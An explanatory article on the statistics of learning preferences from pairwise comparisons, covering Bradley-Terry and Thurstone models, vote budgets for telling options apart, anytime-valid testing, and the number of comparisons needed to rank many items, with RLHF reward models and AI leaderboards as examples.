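# How many pairwise comparisons it takes to determine preferences reliably

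## What does it mean to learn preferences from pairwise comparisons?

A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two options is better. Psychologists, sports statisticians, market researchers and developers of AI systems collect such judgements, largely because people find it easier to choose between two things than to rank a long list. The choices are noisy, since two people may disagree about the same pair and one person may choose differently on different days. Learning preferences from pairwise comparisons means using many of these choices to estimate which options people prefer overall, and how strongly.

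Suppose a chatbot gives four answers, A, B, C and D, to one prompt, say a request to explain to a child why the sky is blue. Each reader sees two of the four, picked at random, and votes for the better one. After 51 votes, A has beaten B by 6 to 3, C by 6 to 2 and D by 6 to 1. B has beaten C by 6 to 4 and D by 6 to 2, and C has beaten D by 6 to 3. (The numbers are invented, and much tidier than real votes would be.)

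Each tally is used to estimate a win probability, the chance that a randomly drawn vote favors the first option over the second, which can't be observed directly. A's six wins in nine votes over B suggest a win probability near 0.67, but a fair coin lands heads at least six times in nine about one time in four, so the true figure could easily be 0.5. The margin, m, is the win probability minus one half. If A's true rate of beating B is two times in three, m is 0.17; if B's true rate of beating C is six times in ten, m is 0.10. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) treats the margin as a reasonable measure of how hard a comparison problem is. ("Dueling bandits" are learning problems in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins.) The closer the margin is to zero, the harder the two options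 are to tell apart, and at zero no finite number of votes can settle which is better.

### From votes to scores

Four answers make six pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Instead of estimating each pair separately, most methods give every item a single score and assume that the probability of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, writes this family of models as one formula, in which the win probability is F(difference in scores) and F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the scores are equal. The two standard models differ only in their choice of F.

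The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve. In its oldest form each item has a positive strength, and

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B).

Strengths of 6, 3, 2 and 1 reproduce the example exactly: A beats B with probability 6/9, C with probability 6/8, and so on. The natural logarithm of an item's strength is its Bradley-Terry score. Writing D for the gap between two scores, the same model becomes

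P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D)),

so D is the logarithm of the odds that A wins.

In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain that this curve follows if a reader perceives each answer's score plus an independent random error, then picks whichever answer looks better at that moment. The errors come from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show that the model also follows from requiring odds to multiply along a chain. If the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 1.5 to 1 for B over C, they must be 3 to 1 for A over C. This strong requirement fixes the A–C win rate at 75% before anyone has voted on A against C. When the model is right, fewer votes are needed because votes on some pairs also give information about others.

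Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, began from perception. The quality an observer sees in an item fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and Thurstone constructed the scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. The general law lets each item have its own spread, σ₁ or σ₂, and lets the two perceptions in one judgement be correlated, with correlation r:

S₁ − S₂ = x √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂),

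where S₁ and S₂ are the scores and x is the point on the standard normal curve that matches the observed share of wins. With every pair free to have its own correlation, the unknowns always outnumber the observations, so Thurstone worked through five cases of increasing simplicity. The last, Case V, assumes equal spreads and no correlation. It is the version that most people now mean by the Thurstone model:

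P(item 1 beats item 2) = Φ((S₁ − S₂) / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and the unit is the common spread. The √2 appears because the difference between two independent draws varies more than either draw does. Thurstone thought Case V suitable for "rather coarse scaling". He was also wary of pooling votes from many people, which he considered safe only if the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features.

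The choice of curve makes little difference in the example. From the A–B and B–C win rates, the Thurstone model predicts that A beats C 75.3% of the time, compared with 75.0% under Bradley-Terry. Chaining from A to D gives 86.8% and 85.7%, respectively. Hamilton and colleagues likewise note that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice. Both models' assumption that one number per item is enough is far riskier, and some real preferences violate it.

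Chess players and AI leaderboards report score gaps in Elo points, where a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. One unit of D is therefore 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. The four answers are as follows.

| Pair | Votes | Win probability | Margin m | Score gap D | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 6–3 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 120 |
| A over C | 6–2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 191 |
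| A over D | 6–1 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 1.79 | 311 |
| B over C | 6–4 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 70 |
| B over D | 6–2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 191 |
| C over D | 6–3 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 120 |

An item with a slightly higher score wins only slightly more than half the votes. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning 64% of votes, a lead of 50 means 57%, and a lead of 10 means 51.4%. For close pairs, m is roughly a quarter of D.

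Thurstone scores need more care because papers use different units. Cattelan fits the model to the choices of 303 Vienna economics students among six universities for a semester abroad. London scores 0.982 and Paris 0.561, and the gap of 0.421 corresponds to a 66% chance that a student prefers London to Paris. Cattelan's unit is the standard deviation of the difference between two perceptions, so the gap can be converted to a probability without dividing by √2. Treating 0.421 as a Bradley-Terry gap would incorrectly give 60%.

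None of these scales has a natural zero. Adding 10 to all four answers' scores changes no win probability, so the votes would look the same whether the answers were all excellent or all useless. Cattelan points out that, for the same reason, results from two separate studies can be put on one scale only if the studies share at least one item.

Analysts usually choose the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, called the maximum-likelihood estimate. This can fail when there are few votes. If D had lost all 24 of its comparisons, it would have no finite estimated score, because lowering its score would always make those losses slightly more probable. The estimates are finite only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

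Around the time of Thurstone's work, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. Zermelo (1929), in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, introduced both the strength formula and the maximum-likelihood method of fitting it. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, which dates the paper a year earlier, the field then saw little work for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952 without citing Zermelo. Arpad Elo's chess ratings, which the United States adopted in the early 1960s, are also based on it.

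### What the votes are for

People who ask how many comparisons they need may be after quite different things. With the four answers, the possible goals include:

- The order of one pair. Is B better than C? This is the closest of the six pairs, so it is also the hardest to settle.
- The best item. A has to come out ahead of B, C and D, but the order of C and D is irrelevant.
- The top k items. The top two are A and B, and the difficulty lies almost entirely in separating B from C.
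- The full order. All three neighbouring pairs (A–B, B–C and C–D) have to come out right at once.
- The scores themselves. It takes more evidence to say that A leads B by 120 Elo points, give or take 20, than to say that A leads.
- A rule that scores items nobody has compared, such as a fifth answer, or answers to some other prompt. Here the tallies alone are no help, and the rule has to work from features of the text.

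Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, treat finding the best item, the top k and the full order as one kind of problem, sorting items into groups of preset sizes. These goals can still require very different numbers of comparisons. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe two results that rest on the same assumptions about the voters. A number of comparisons proportional to the number of items is enough to find an item close to the best, but any method that produces an approximately correct full order needs, in the worst case, a number proportional to the square of the number of items. Going from 10 items to 1,000 multiplies the first number by about 100 and the second by about 10,000.

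Votes are noisy, so any finite number of them can give a wrong answer. A guarantee must therefore include a failure probability, f, which is the allowed chance that the procedure returns a wrong answer. If f is 0.05, the procedure may be wrong in one run out of twenty. Some guarantees also accept a near miss, such as any answer whose win probability against the true best is within 0.01 of one half. We can't say how many comparisons are needed until we fix the goal, the failure probability and any tolerance for near misses, and even then the number depends on margins that nobody knows beforehand. For an existing dataset, the total number of comparisons, N, is already fixed, so the question is how often a conclusion from that many votes would be wrong.

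Much of the dueling-bandit literature measures regret, a running penalty for choosing inferior options, rather than the number of comparisons. Regret suits a search engine that tries out results on live users. For someone who pays annotators by the vote, a comparison between two bad answers costs the same as any other, so the number of comparisons matters instead.

The number of comparisons needed also depends on which pairs are compared. In a fixed design, someone decides how many votes each pair will get before seeing any results, for example ten votes for each of the six pairs. In an adaptive design, earlier votes determine which pair to compare next. *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) uses the terms passive and active for the same distinction. An adaptive procedure for finding the best of the four answers might drop D after its 6–1 loss to A and use the remaining votes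 to compare A with B.

### What "best" means without a score

If every item has a score, the best item is the one with the highest score. There are two common definitions of the best item that don't assume scores.

An item's Borda score is the probability that it beats an opponent drawn at random from the other items. A's score is the average of 0.67, 0.75 and 0.86, which is 0.76; B, C and D score 0.56, 0.44 and 0.24. A Condorcet winner is an item that beats every other item with probability above one half, as A does here. Some item always has the highest Borda score, but there may be no Condorcet winner. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) gives MSLR-WEB10k, a dataset for ranking web-search results, as a real example with no Condorcet winner.

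Even when both exist, the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner can be different items. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015) gives an example in which one item beats every rival 51% of the time, while a second item beats the first 49% of the time and every other item all of the time. With four items, the first is the Condorcet winner but has a Borda score of only 0.51, compared with 0.83 for the second. Many people would prefer the second item. Finding the Condorcet winner in this example also takes many comparisons, because its win rate against each rival is only 0.01 above one half.

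Two conditions describe how orderly a set of preferences is.

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if A beats B more often than not and B beats C more often than not, then A beats C more often than not. A cycle in which C then beats A 55% of the time violates it.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: under the same conditions, A beats C at least as often as the larger of the other two rates. Since A beats B 67% of the time and B beats C 60%, A must beat C at least 67% of the time. The example's 75% passes; a rate of 55% would satisfy the weak condition and violate the strong one.

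Leaving ties aside, the weak condition is enough to put all the items in a single order, and *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026) notes that the top item is then a Condorcet winner. The strong condition adds that every other item does worst against that winner. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone preferences always satisfy the strong condition, but so do many others. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, give examples of strongly transitive preferences that both models fit poorly. Heckel and colleagues point out that under Bradley-Terry, Thurstone or the strong condition, the Borda scores put the items in the same order as the model does, so the disagreement over what "best" means disappears. The disagreement remains in the 51% case because that case violates the strong condition,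 since the Condorcet winner beats the weak items less often than the runner-up does.

### Where AI developers use such votes

One use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models towards answers that people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and developers use the votes to fit a reward model, which gives any answer to a prompt a single score. The Bradley-Terry formula links the votes to the scores, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The goal is the last on the list above, a rule for answers nobody has compared, and developers have to fit it to pairs that often get only one vote each. The other large use is the arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models and the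 votes feed a public leaderboard. The company Arena runs the best-known one and leaves out votes cast when visitors pick the models by name. Its ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, which it released under its earlier name, LMArena, fits the Bradley-Terry model. In the sample output, seven consecutive models, from OpenAI's o3 down to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, lie within about 18 Elo points, which implies that the highest would beat the lowest in about 53 votes out of 100.

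## How many votes does it take to tell which of two options is preferred?

To test whether readers prefer B to C, researchers usually fix the number of votes, N, in advance and declare a preference only if the split is too uneven to attribute to chance. The significance level, usually 5%, is the maximum chance of declaring a preference that readers don't have (a false positive). The power is the chance of detecting a real preference.

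Together, these two requirements fix N. If the votes are independent and close to coin flips, the share that B wins varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√N). A two-sided test at 5% significance declares a preference when the share lands more than 1.96 standard deviations from one half, in either direction. If the true margin is m, the share centers on ½ + m. It clears the cutoff 90% of the time only if that center lies a further 1.28 standard deviations out. So

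m = (1.96 + 1.28) / (2√N),

which rearranges to

N = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4m²) ≈ 2.63 / m².

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) proposes this formula for budgeting human evaluations of AI models. Other requirements change only the two constants. For example, at 80% power, 0.84 replaces 1.28 and N falls to 1.96/m².

The margin is squared because noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes. Detecting a margin half as large means halving the noise, which takes four times as many votes. The table shows how many decisive votes (votes that aren't ties) are needed at 5% significance.

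| Win probability | Margin m | Elo gap | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 147 | 49 | 66 |
| 0.64 | 0.14 | 100 | 100 | 134 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 70 | 196 | 263 |
| 0.571 | 0.071 | 50 | 384 | 514 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 35 | 785 | 1,051 |
| 0.52 | 0.02 | 14 | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 0.514 | 0.014 | 10 | 9,500 | 12,700 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 7 | 19,600 | 26,300 |

B's 6–4 record against C in the earlier example is therefore almost no evidence that B is preferred. If B's true win rate against C is 60%, it takes 263 votes, not 10, to tell which is preferred. These are best-case figures, since careless or repeat voters raise the number of votes needed.

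For close pairs m is about D/4, so the same law in Bradley-Terry terms is N ≈ 42/D². Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins (2022), in *On the number of trials needed to distinguish similar alternatives*, prove that no test can improve on this scaling. In the limit of small gaps, the exact minimum for telling a known gap D from no difference is 43/D², with one item from each side and both error rates at 5%. In most of their tests on real datasets, the results stayed within 3% of the predicted dependence on the gap. They also found that when systems B and C can each supply several answers, a judge who ranks four answers together, two from each system, provides about as much evidence as 2.6 separate votes, though ranking four answers is more work.

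### The information in one vote

Information theory leads to the same law. A vote for B is 1 + 2m times as likely if B has margin m as if readers have no preference, and a vote for C is 1 − 2m times as likely. When B's margin is real, the average natural logarithm of this ratio is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measured in nats. For small margins it is about 2m² per vote. Most of the evidence cancels out because each vote for B adds about 2m to the total, each vote for C subtracts slightly more, and votes for B are only a little more common.

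At a 60% win rate, each vote carries 0.020 nats of information. If everyone preferred B, each vote would carry 0.69 nats, as much as 34 votes at 60%. Multiplying 2.63/m² votes by 2m² nats per vote gives about 5.3 nats, whatever the margin m.

Lee proves that a test needs a minimum amount of this information to reach given error rates. If the votes supply K nats in total, the false-positive rate and the miss rate must add up to at least ½e^(−K). Rates of 5% and 10% therefore require at least 1.2 nats, or about 60 votes at a 60% win rate. The standard test needs 263 votes, more than four times as many. The theorem supports the 1/m² scaling, but its constant is loose, as Lee notes.

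The same paper lets the margin differ from prompt to prompt and proves that enough total information is also sufficient for detection, up to constants. Evaluators can't use the test in the proof, however, because it weights each vote by the margin on its prompt, including the direction, and they don't have those margins beforehand. Suppose B wins 70% of votes on half the prompts and 30% on the other half, and each prompt gets one vote. Each vote carries 0.08 nats by Lee's measure. But the overall win rate is exactly 50%, so unless the evaluator can tell the two groups of prompts apart, any number of votes will look like fair coin flips. If every vote uses a freshly drawn prompt and the aim is to learn which option people prefer overall, m is the average margin across prompts, and 2.63/m² applies directly.

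According to Lee, concentrating votes on the more revealing prompts doesn't save votes in the worst case. Suppose prompts come in types, such as coding and poetry, and an evaluator gives one type fewer votes than its share of real use. The whole difference between the two options might lie in that type, where the evaluator is least likely to detect it. Splitting votes in proportion to use protects best against this, up to a constant factor.

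A two-stage scheme can do better if a few types account for most of the difference. It first collects some votes on every type, then collects the rest on the types with the largest apparent margins. Lee replayed existing votes and found little such concentration to exploit. Average power rose from 6.7% to 8.1% on MT-Bench, which has a fixed set of prompts, and didn't improve on Chatbot Arena. The scheme's final test also uses only votes on the selected types, so it can show that B and C differ on at least one type without showing which one people prefer overall.

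### Stopping early when the margin is known

A fixed sample wastes votes whenever the early ones are lopsided. Suppose we know that one option wins 60% of the time, but not which one. We start with even odds that it is B. Each vote for B multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote for C divides them by 1.5. For a failure probability f of 5%, we stop when the odds reach 19 to 1 in either direction. A lead of seven votes gives odds of 17 to 1 and a lead of eight gives 26 to 1, so we stop as soon as one option is eight votes ahead.

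The better option's lead grows by 0.2 per vote on average (0.6 − 0.4), so a lead of 8 takes about 40 votes. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, prove the general bound on the average:

N ≤ (1 / 2m) × ln((1 − f) / f) / ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the win probability of the better option and the ratio of logarithms is rounded up to a whole number, here 8. The exact average in this case is 37 votes, and the rule picks the wrong option in 3.8% of runs. Taking the majority of a fixed sample would need about 65 votes to get the error down to 5%, and 77 to match 3.8%. The saving is about half at this error rate and approaches three quarters as f becomes very small. These are averages, though, and an unlucky run can go on much longer.

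Both numbers are far below the 263 in the table because "no preference" isn't a possible answer here. The rule only has to tell 60–40 from 40–60. Those are twice as far apart as 60–40 and 50–50, so by the square law the rule needs about a quarter as many votes.

In practice nobody knows the margin, and the rule often picks the wrong option if the guess is too high. With a true win rate of 52%, waiting for a lead of 8 takes 62 votes on average and picks the wrong option in 35% of runs. If the guess is too low, the rule is reliable but uses more votes than necessary. At a true win rate of 70%, waiting for a lead of 8 takes about 20 votes, while a rule designed for 70% would need at most 10.

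One remedy is to test for a large margin, then for half of it, then for a quarter, and so on until the answer is clear. The allowed failure probability has to cover all the rounds, which costs something. da Silveira and Smid (2020), in *An Instance-Based Algorithm for Deciding the Bias of a Coin*, achieve an expected number of flips of order

(ln ln(1/m) + ln(1/f)) / m²

without being told m. The double logarithm is the price of not knowing the margin. Farrell proved in 1964, in a theorem restated in *A nonasymptotic law of iterated logarithm for general M-estimators* (2019), that for normally distributed data no method reliable at every margin can avoid it as the margin shrinks to zero. It grows extremely slowly, from 0.8 at m = 0.1 to 1.9 at m = 0.001, so in practice the constants hidden in "of order" matter more.

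### Why checking repeatedly causes false positives

Another tempting way to handle an unknown margin is to run the ordinary 5% test every so often and stop when it comes out significant. Each check gives chance another opportunity to produce a lopsided tally. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated the damage when two treatments are in fact equally good:

| Number of checks at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
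|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With no limit on the number of checks, a false positive is certain, as Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) note in *Always Valid Inference*. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which Balsubramani and Ramdas (2015) explain in *Sequential Nonparametric Testing with the Law of the Iterated Logarithm*. After t flips of a fair coin, the ordinary test rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair if the counts of heads and tails differ by more than 1.96√t. But as the flips continue, the difference keeps returning to about √(2t ln ln t), which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √t.

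People often check for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, cited in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022), 56% admitted to this. The same mistake is easy to make with leaderboards. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times. Standard 5% methods produced at least one false statement about the ranks in 30% to 51% of runs.

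Pocock's remedy is to use a stricter significance threshold at every check, 1.58% for five planned checks and 1.06% for ten. This keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%, but the experimenter has to choose the maximum number of checks beforehand.

### Tests that allow checking at any time

Anytime-valid tests remove that restriction. They keep the chance of ever announcing a false preference below a chosen level, no matter how often anyone checks the results or why they stop collecting votes.

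They are easiest to understand through betting. Suppose a gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each vote, stakes 20% of their current money on B at even odds. If readers have no preference, the bets are fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. An experimenter can therefore declare a preference for B as soon as the money reaches 20 units.

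If B wins 60% of votes, the logarithm of the gambler's money grows by an average of 0.020 per vote, which is exactly the information in a vote. The gambler needs about 150 votes to reach 20 units. An experimenter who doesn't know which option to back can split the starting money between them, but the successful half has to grow forty-fold, which takes about 183 votes. That is fewer than the 263 votes the fixed test needs, but a 20% stake is ideal for a 60% win rate, and at 52% the same gambler would usually go broke.

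In a second paper from 2026, *Certified Corruption Budgets*, Khosravi and Huo handle this by running 14 gamblers side by side on arena votes. Their stakes range from about 0.5% to half of their money, and the test uses their average wealth. At worst, only one of them does well, and its wealth must grow another fourteen-fold to make up for the rest, which takes roughly 130 extra votes at a 60% win rate. Johari and colleagues instead spread the bets over a continuous range of effect sizes. The choice of range made little difference in their simulations, where a variance ten times too large or too small lengthened the average experiment by less than 5%.

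In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) tested the approach on surveys in which people choose between two profiles with randomly assigned attributes, such as two political candidates. They simulated voters with no preferences and checked the results after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. An ordinary test of one attribute gave a false positive in about 35% of simulations, while the anytime-valid test did so in fewer than 5%.

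This protection reduces power somewhat. In data from 18,021 respondents choosing between asylum seekers, ordinary intervals detected 24 of 27 effects and anytime-valid ones detected 20. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares neighbouring models on a benchmark leaderboard, where switching to the anytime-valid method left five of nine pairs unresolved instead of four. So a fixed test is better for someone who will look at the results only once and has a good idea of the margin.

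The same method works when the votes are a language model's answers. Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, keep generating answers to a prompt until they can certify that one answer has more than half the model's probability. In their experiments, the number of answers needed was inversely proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as expected from the theory.

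### What to do with ties

The numbers above are for decisive votes. If a fraction t of votes are ties and the analyst drops them, the total number of votes needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − t). Lee finds a median tie rate of 21% among close pairs on Chatbot Arena. At that rate, getting 1,051 decisive votes would take about 1,330 votes in all.

Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives nearly the same total, with N again about 2.63 / ((1 − t)m²). Half-wins shrink the margin to (1 − t)m, which Lee takes as a sign that more votes are needed. But they also reduce the variance, and 2.63/m² has to be corrected for this because it assumes every vote is a win or a loss. In a betting test, a tie leaves the gambler's money unchanged.

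The treatment of ties matters more for interpreting the result. If 90% of readers see no difference and the rest split 60–40 in favor of B, B has a win probability of 0.6 among decisive votes, but only 6% of all readers prefer B and 4% prefer C.

### Can a pilot study supply the margin?

The formula requires m, which the experiment is meant to measure. Lee advises collecting a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes, estimating m from it, and putting the estimate into 2.63/m². In the paper's example, one model wins 56% of 50 votes, so the estimated margin is 0.06 and the full study needs 731 votes.

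A pilot of 50 votes is too small for that calculation. The standard error of m is 0.07, which is larger than the estimate, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.20. The required number of votes could therefore be as low as 67 or arbitrarily large, and the other model might be better.

If the true margin is 0.06, nearly one pilot in four would show at least 31 wins in 50, and the formula would then recommend 183 votes or fewer. A study of 183 votes has only a 37% chance of detecting the difference. Roughly another one in four pilots would show a tie or the wrong model ahead. A larger pilot doesn't solve the problem, because reducing the standard error to 30% of m takes about 2.8/m² votes, more than the main study needs.

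Fifty votes are enough to tell easy comparisons from hard ones, and Lee also recommends running a pilot to do this. If the result is 40–10, the main study can be small. A 28–22 result rules out a margin as large as 0.25 but shows little else.

Reusing pilot votes is also risky. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* describes researchers who find nothing significant in a pilot, add participants and test the combined data again, which is a form of repeated checking. Medical trials sometimes use early results to change the sample size, but *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, says the protocol should specify beforehand how the analysis will adjust for multiple looks at the data.

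It is usually better to plan for the smallest margin that would matter. If a win rate below 55% wouldn't change anyone's decision, the plan should call for 1,051 decisive votes, whatever a pilot shows. If the true margin is larger, an anytime-valid test can avoid collecting many of the surplus votes. In simulations by Molitor and colleagues, it saved over 20% of the planned sample on average when the true effect was 25% larger than planned for, and 65% to 80% when it was two to three times as large.

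## How does the number grow when there are many items to rank?

A hundred items form 4,950 pairs. Detecting a 55% win rate takes 1,051 votes per pair, so giving every pair that many would take 5.2 million votes. Ranking usually takes far fewer, because votes on one pair also help place other items. In a fixed design, the total depends mainly on how close the scores are at the ranks that matter.

### Linking every item to the rest

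Suppose voters compare A only with B, and C only with D. Their votes may show that A beats B and C beats D, but not whether A beats C. Raising the scores of both A and B by the same amount fits the votes equally well, so the votes can't determine the scores, and more votes on the same two pairs don't help.

Linking n items takes only n − 1 pairs if they are chosen carefully. It takes more if they are chosen at random, because random selection tends to miss a few items altogether. If each item is paired with d different opponents on average, the probability that a given item has no opponents is about e^(−d), so about n × e^(−d) items have none. That number falls to one when d reaches ln n. Since each pair involves two items, the threshold for linking all the items is about (n ln n)/2 distinct pairs, which is 230 pairs for 100 items and 3,450 for 1,000.

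At the threshold, the chance that every item is linked to the rest is only about 37%. For 100 items, it takes about 380 random pairs to raise that chance to 95%. Shah and Wainwright (2015) point out in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* that with half the threshold number of pairs, on average at least √n of the n items are not compared with any other, or at least ten items out of 100.

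Linking the items through comparisons makes their scores well defined. The maximum-likelihood estimates can still be infinite, but this is less likely when each item has many opponents. A few hundred votes are a tiny fraction of the number needed for accurate scores.

### How accurate the scores are

Let c be the average number of comparisons per item. Each comparison involves two items, so the total is N = nc/2. Chen, Gao and Zhang (2021), in *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking*, study random pairs that each get the same number of votes. They prove that the largest squared error among the maximum-likelihood scores is, with high probability, at most

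constant × (ln n) / c.

The constant depends on the spread of the scores (the highest minus the lowest). The proof requires a bounded spread and enough compared pairs to link the items.

The error depends on c, the number of comparisons per item, because an item's score is estimated by averaging its votes. If its opponents' scores are close to its own and already well estimated, the item's estimated score has a variance of about 4/c, or a standard error of about 2/√c. With 100 comparisons per item, the standard error is about 0.2, or 35 Elo points. With 10,000, it is about 3.5 Elo points.

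The ln n factor comes from the largest error, which for n independent normal errors is roughly √(2 ln n) standard errors, or 3.0 for 100 items and 3.7 for 1,000. The average squared error has no such factor. As items are added, the total number of votes therefore has to grow in proportion to n to keep the typical error the same size, and in proportion to n ln n to keep the largest error the same size.

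In sports data, c varies widely. Fang and colleagues list a tennis dataset with 130,000 matches among 1,800 players (144 per player), a chess dataset with 65,000 games among 8,600 players (15 per player), and a basketball dataset with 72,600 games among 30 teams (4,840 per team). The standard errors would be at best about 29 Elo points for tennis, 89 for chess and 5 for basketball. The real errors are larger because many games are between badly matched opponents and because skill changes over the years.

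### Finding the top k

To find the top k of n items exactly, we need each of them to have a higher estimated score than every item outside the top k. The most underestimated of the top k items will have an estimate about √(2 ln k) standard errors too low, and the most overestimated of the other n − k will have one about √(2 ln(n − k)) standard errors too high. The gap D between the true scores of the items ranked k and k + 1 has to exceed the sum of these two errors.

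If the variance of one estimated score is V/c, squaring both sides gives

c × D² > 2V × (√ln k + √ln(n − k))².

Chen and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood finds the exact top k if c × D² exceeds the right-hand side by any fixed percentage and n is large enough. If c × D² falls short by any fixed percentage, every method fails at least 95% of the time on some set of scores. Earlier work had found the same dependence on n, k and D but not the constant.

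Take 100 items, with k = 10, D = 0.2 and V = 4. A gap of 0.2 is 35 Elo points, or a 55% win rate. Then √ln 10 = 1.52 and √ln 90 = 2.12, and their sum squared is 13.2. So

c > 2 × 4 × 13.2 / 0.04 ≈ 2,650 comparisons per item,

or about 132,000 in all. Spread evenly, that is only 27 votes per pair, compared with 1,051 when a pair has to be settled by its own votes.

The next table keeps D at 0.2 and V at 4.

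| Items | Top k | Comparisons per item | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 920 | 46,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 2,650 | 132,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 3,130 | 156,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3,430 | 1.7 million |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4,140 | 21 million |

Going from 100 items to 10,000 raises the number of comparisons per item by only about half. Most of the growth in the total comes from having more items. The gap D matters more, since halving it quadruples every number in the table. In practice, adding items often shrinks the gaps, because more items have to fit into the same range of quality.

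The condition is sharp only as n grows, and for 100 items it leaves some risk of error. Suppose the top ten items share one score and the other ninety share a score 0.2 lower. By the normal approximation, with 2,650 comparisons per item, a given lower item overtakes a given top-ten item about once in 7,300 runs. There are 900 such pairs, so the failure probability could be as high as 12%. Bringing it below 5% takes about 3,000 comparisons per item, or 150,000 in all.

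The impossibility half of the theorem also requires each compared pair to get a number of votes of order (ln n)⁸ or more, and (ln n)⁸ is about 200,000 for 100 items. Chen and colleagues attribute this requirement to the limits of their proof technique, and the simple argument from the two largest errors suggests that the threshold doesn't depend on it. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026), a paper on ranking language models separately for each task, still uses the theorem as its benchmark for ranking on a single task.

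### How the spread of scores changes V

V measures how little an average vote reveals about an item near the borderline. A vote between items whose scores differ by x has variance

v(x) = e^x / (1 + e^x)²,

which under Bradley-Terry is also the information it carries about the gap. The information is greatest at x = 0, where it equals 1/4. Chen and colleagues define V as the largest value of

1 / [(k/n) × v(a) + (1 − k/n) × v(b)]

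over all non-negative a and b whose sum is at most the spread. This corresponds to the least informative opponents, with a share k/n of the items at distance a from the borderline and the rest at distance b.

V is 4 when all the scores are nearly equal, so the worked example is a best case. If most opponents are much weaker than the borderline items, the borderline items win nearly every vote against them, and those votes hardly help to separate one borderline item from another.

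Spectral ranking is a popular alternative to maximum likelihood. The best-known version, Rank Centrality, sets up a random walk that tends to move from each item to the ones that have beaten it. The share of time the walk spends at an item, in the long run, estimates its strength. Chen and colleagues prove that spectral ranking has a condition of the same form as maximum likelihood but with a larger constant in place of V, except when the spread is zero. With n = 100, k = 10 and D = 0.2, the formulas give:

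| Spread of scores | Elo points | V | Votes with maximum likelihood | Votes with spectral ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 0 | 4.0 | 132,000 | 132,000 |
| 2 | 347 | 8.4 | 277,000 | 297,000 |
| 3 | 521 | 15.2 | 504,000 | 558,000 |
| 5 | 869 | 32.3 | 1.07 million | 1.72 million |

An earlier experiment found the two methods almost equally accurate. Chen and colleagues explain that it gave the top k items one score and all the others another, which makes the methods equivalent for large n. In their own simulations, with 200 items and about 100,000 votes, maximum likelihood did better whenever the scores were more varied.

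### Counting wins

The simplest method ranks items by the number of comparisons they win. Shah and Wainwright prove that, up to a constant factor, no method improves on it for finding the k items with the highest Borda scores. They assume nothing about the win probabilities, so the result holds even if A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. The proof works because the share of comparisons an item wins against randomly drawn opponents directly estimates its Borda score.

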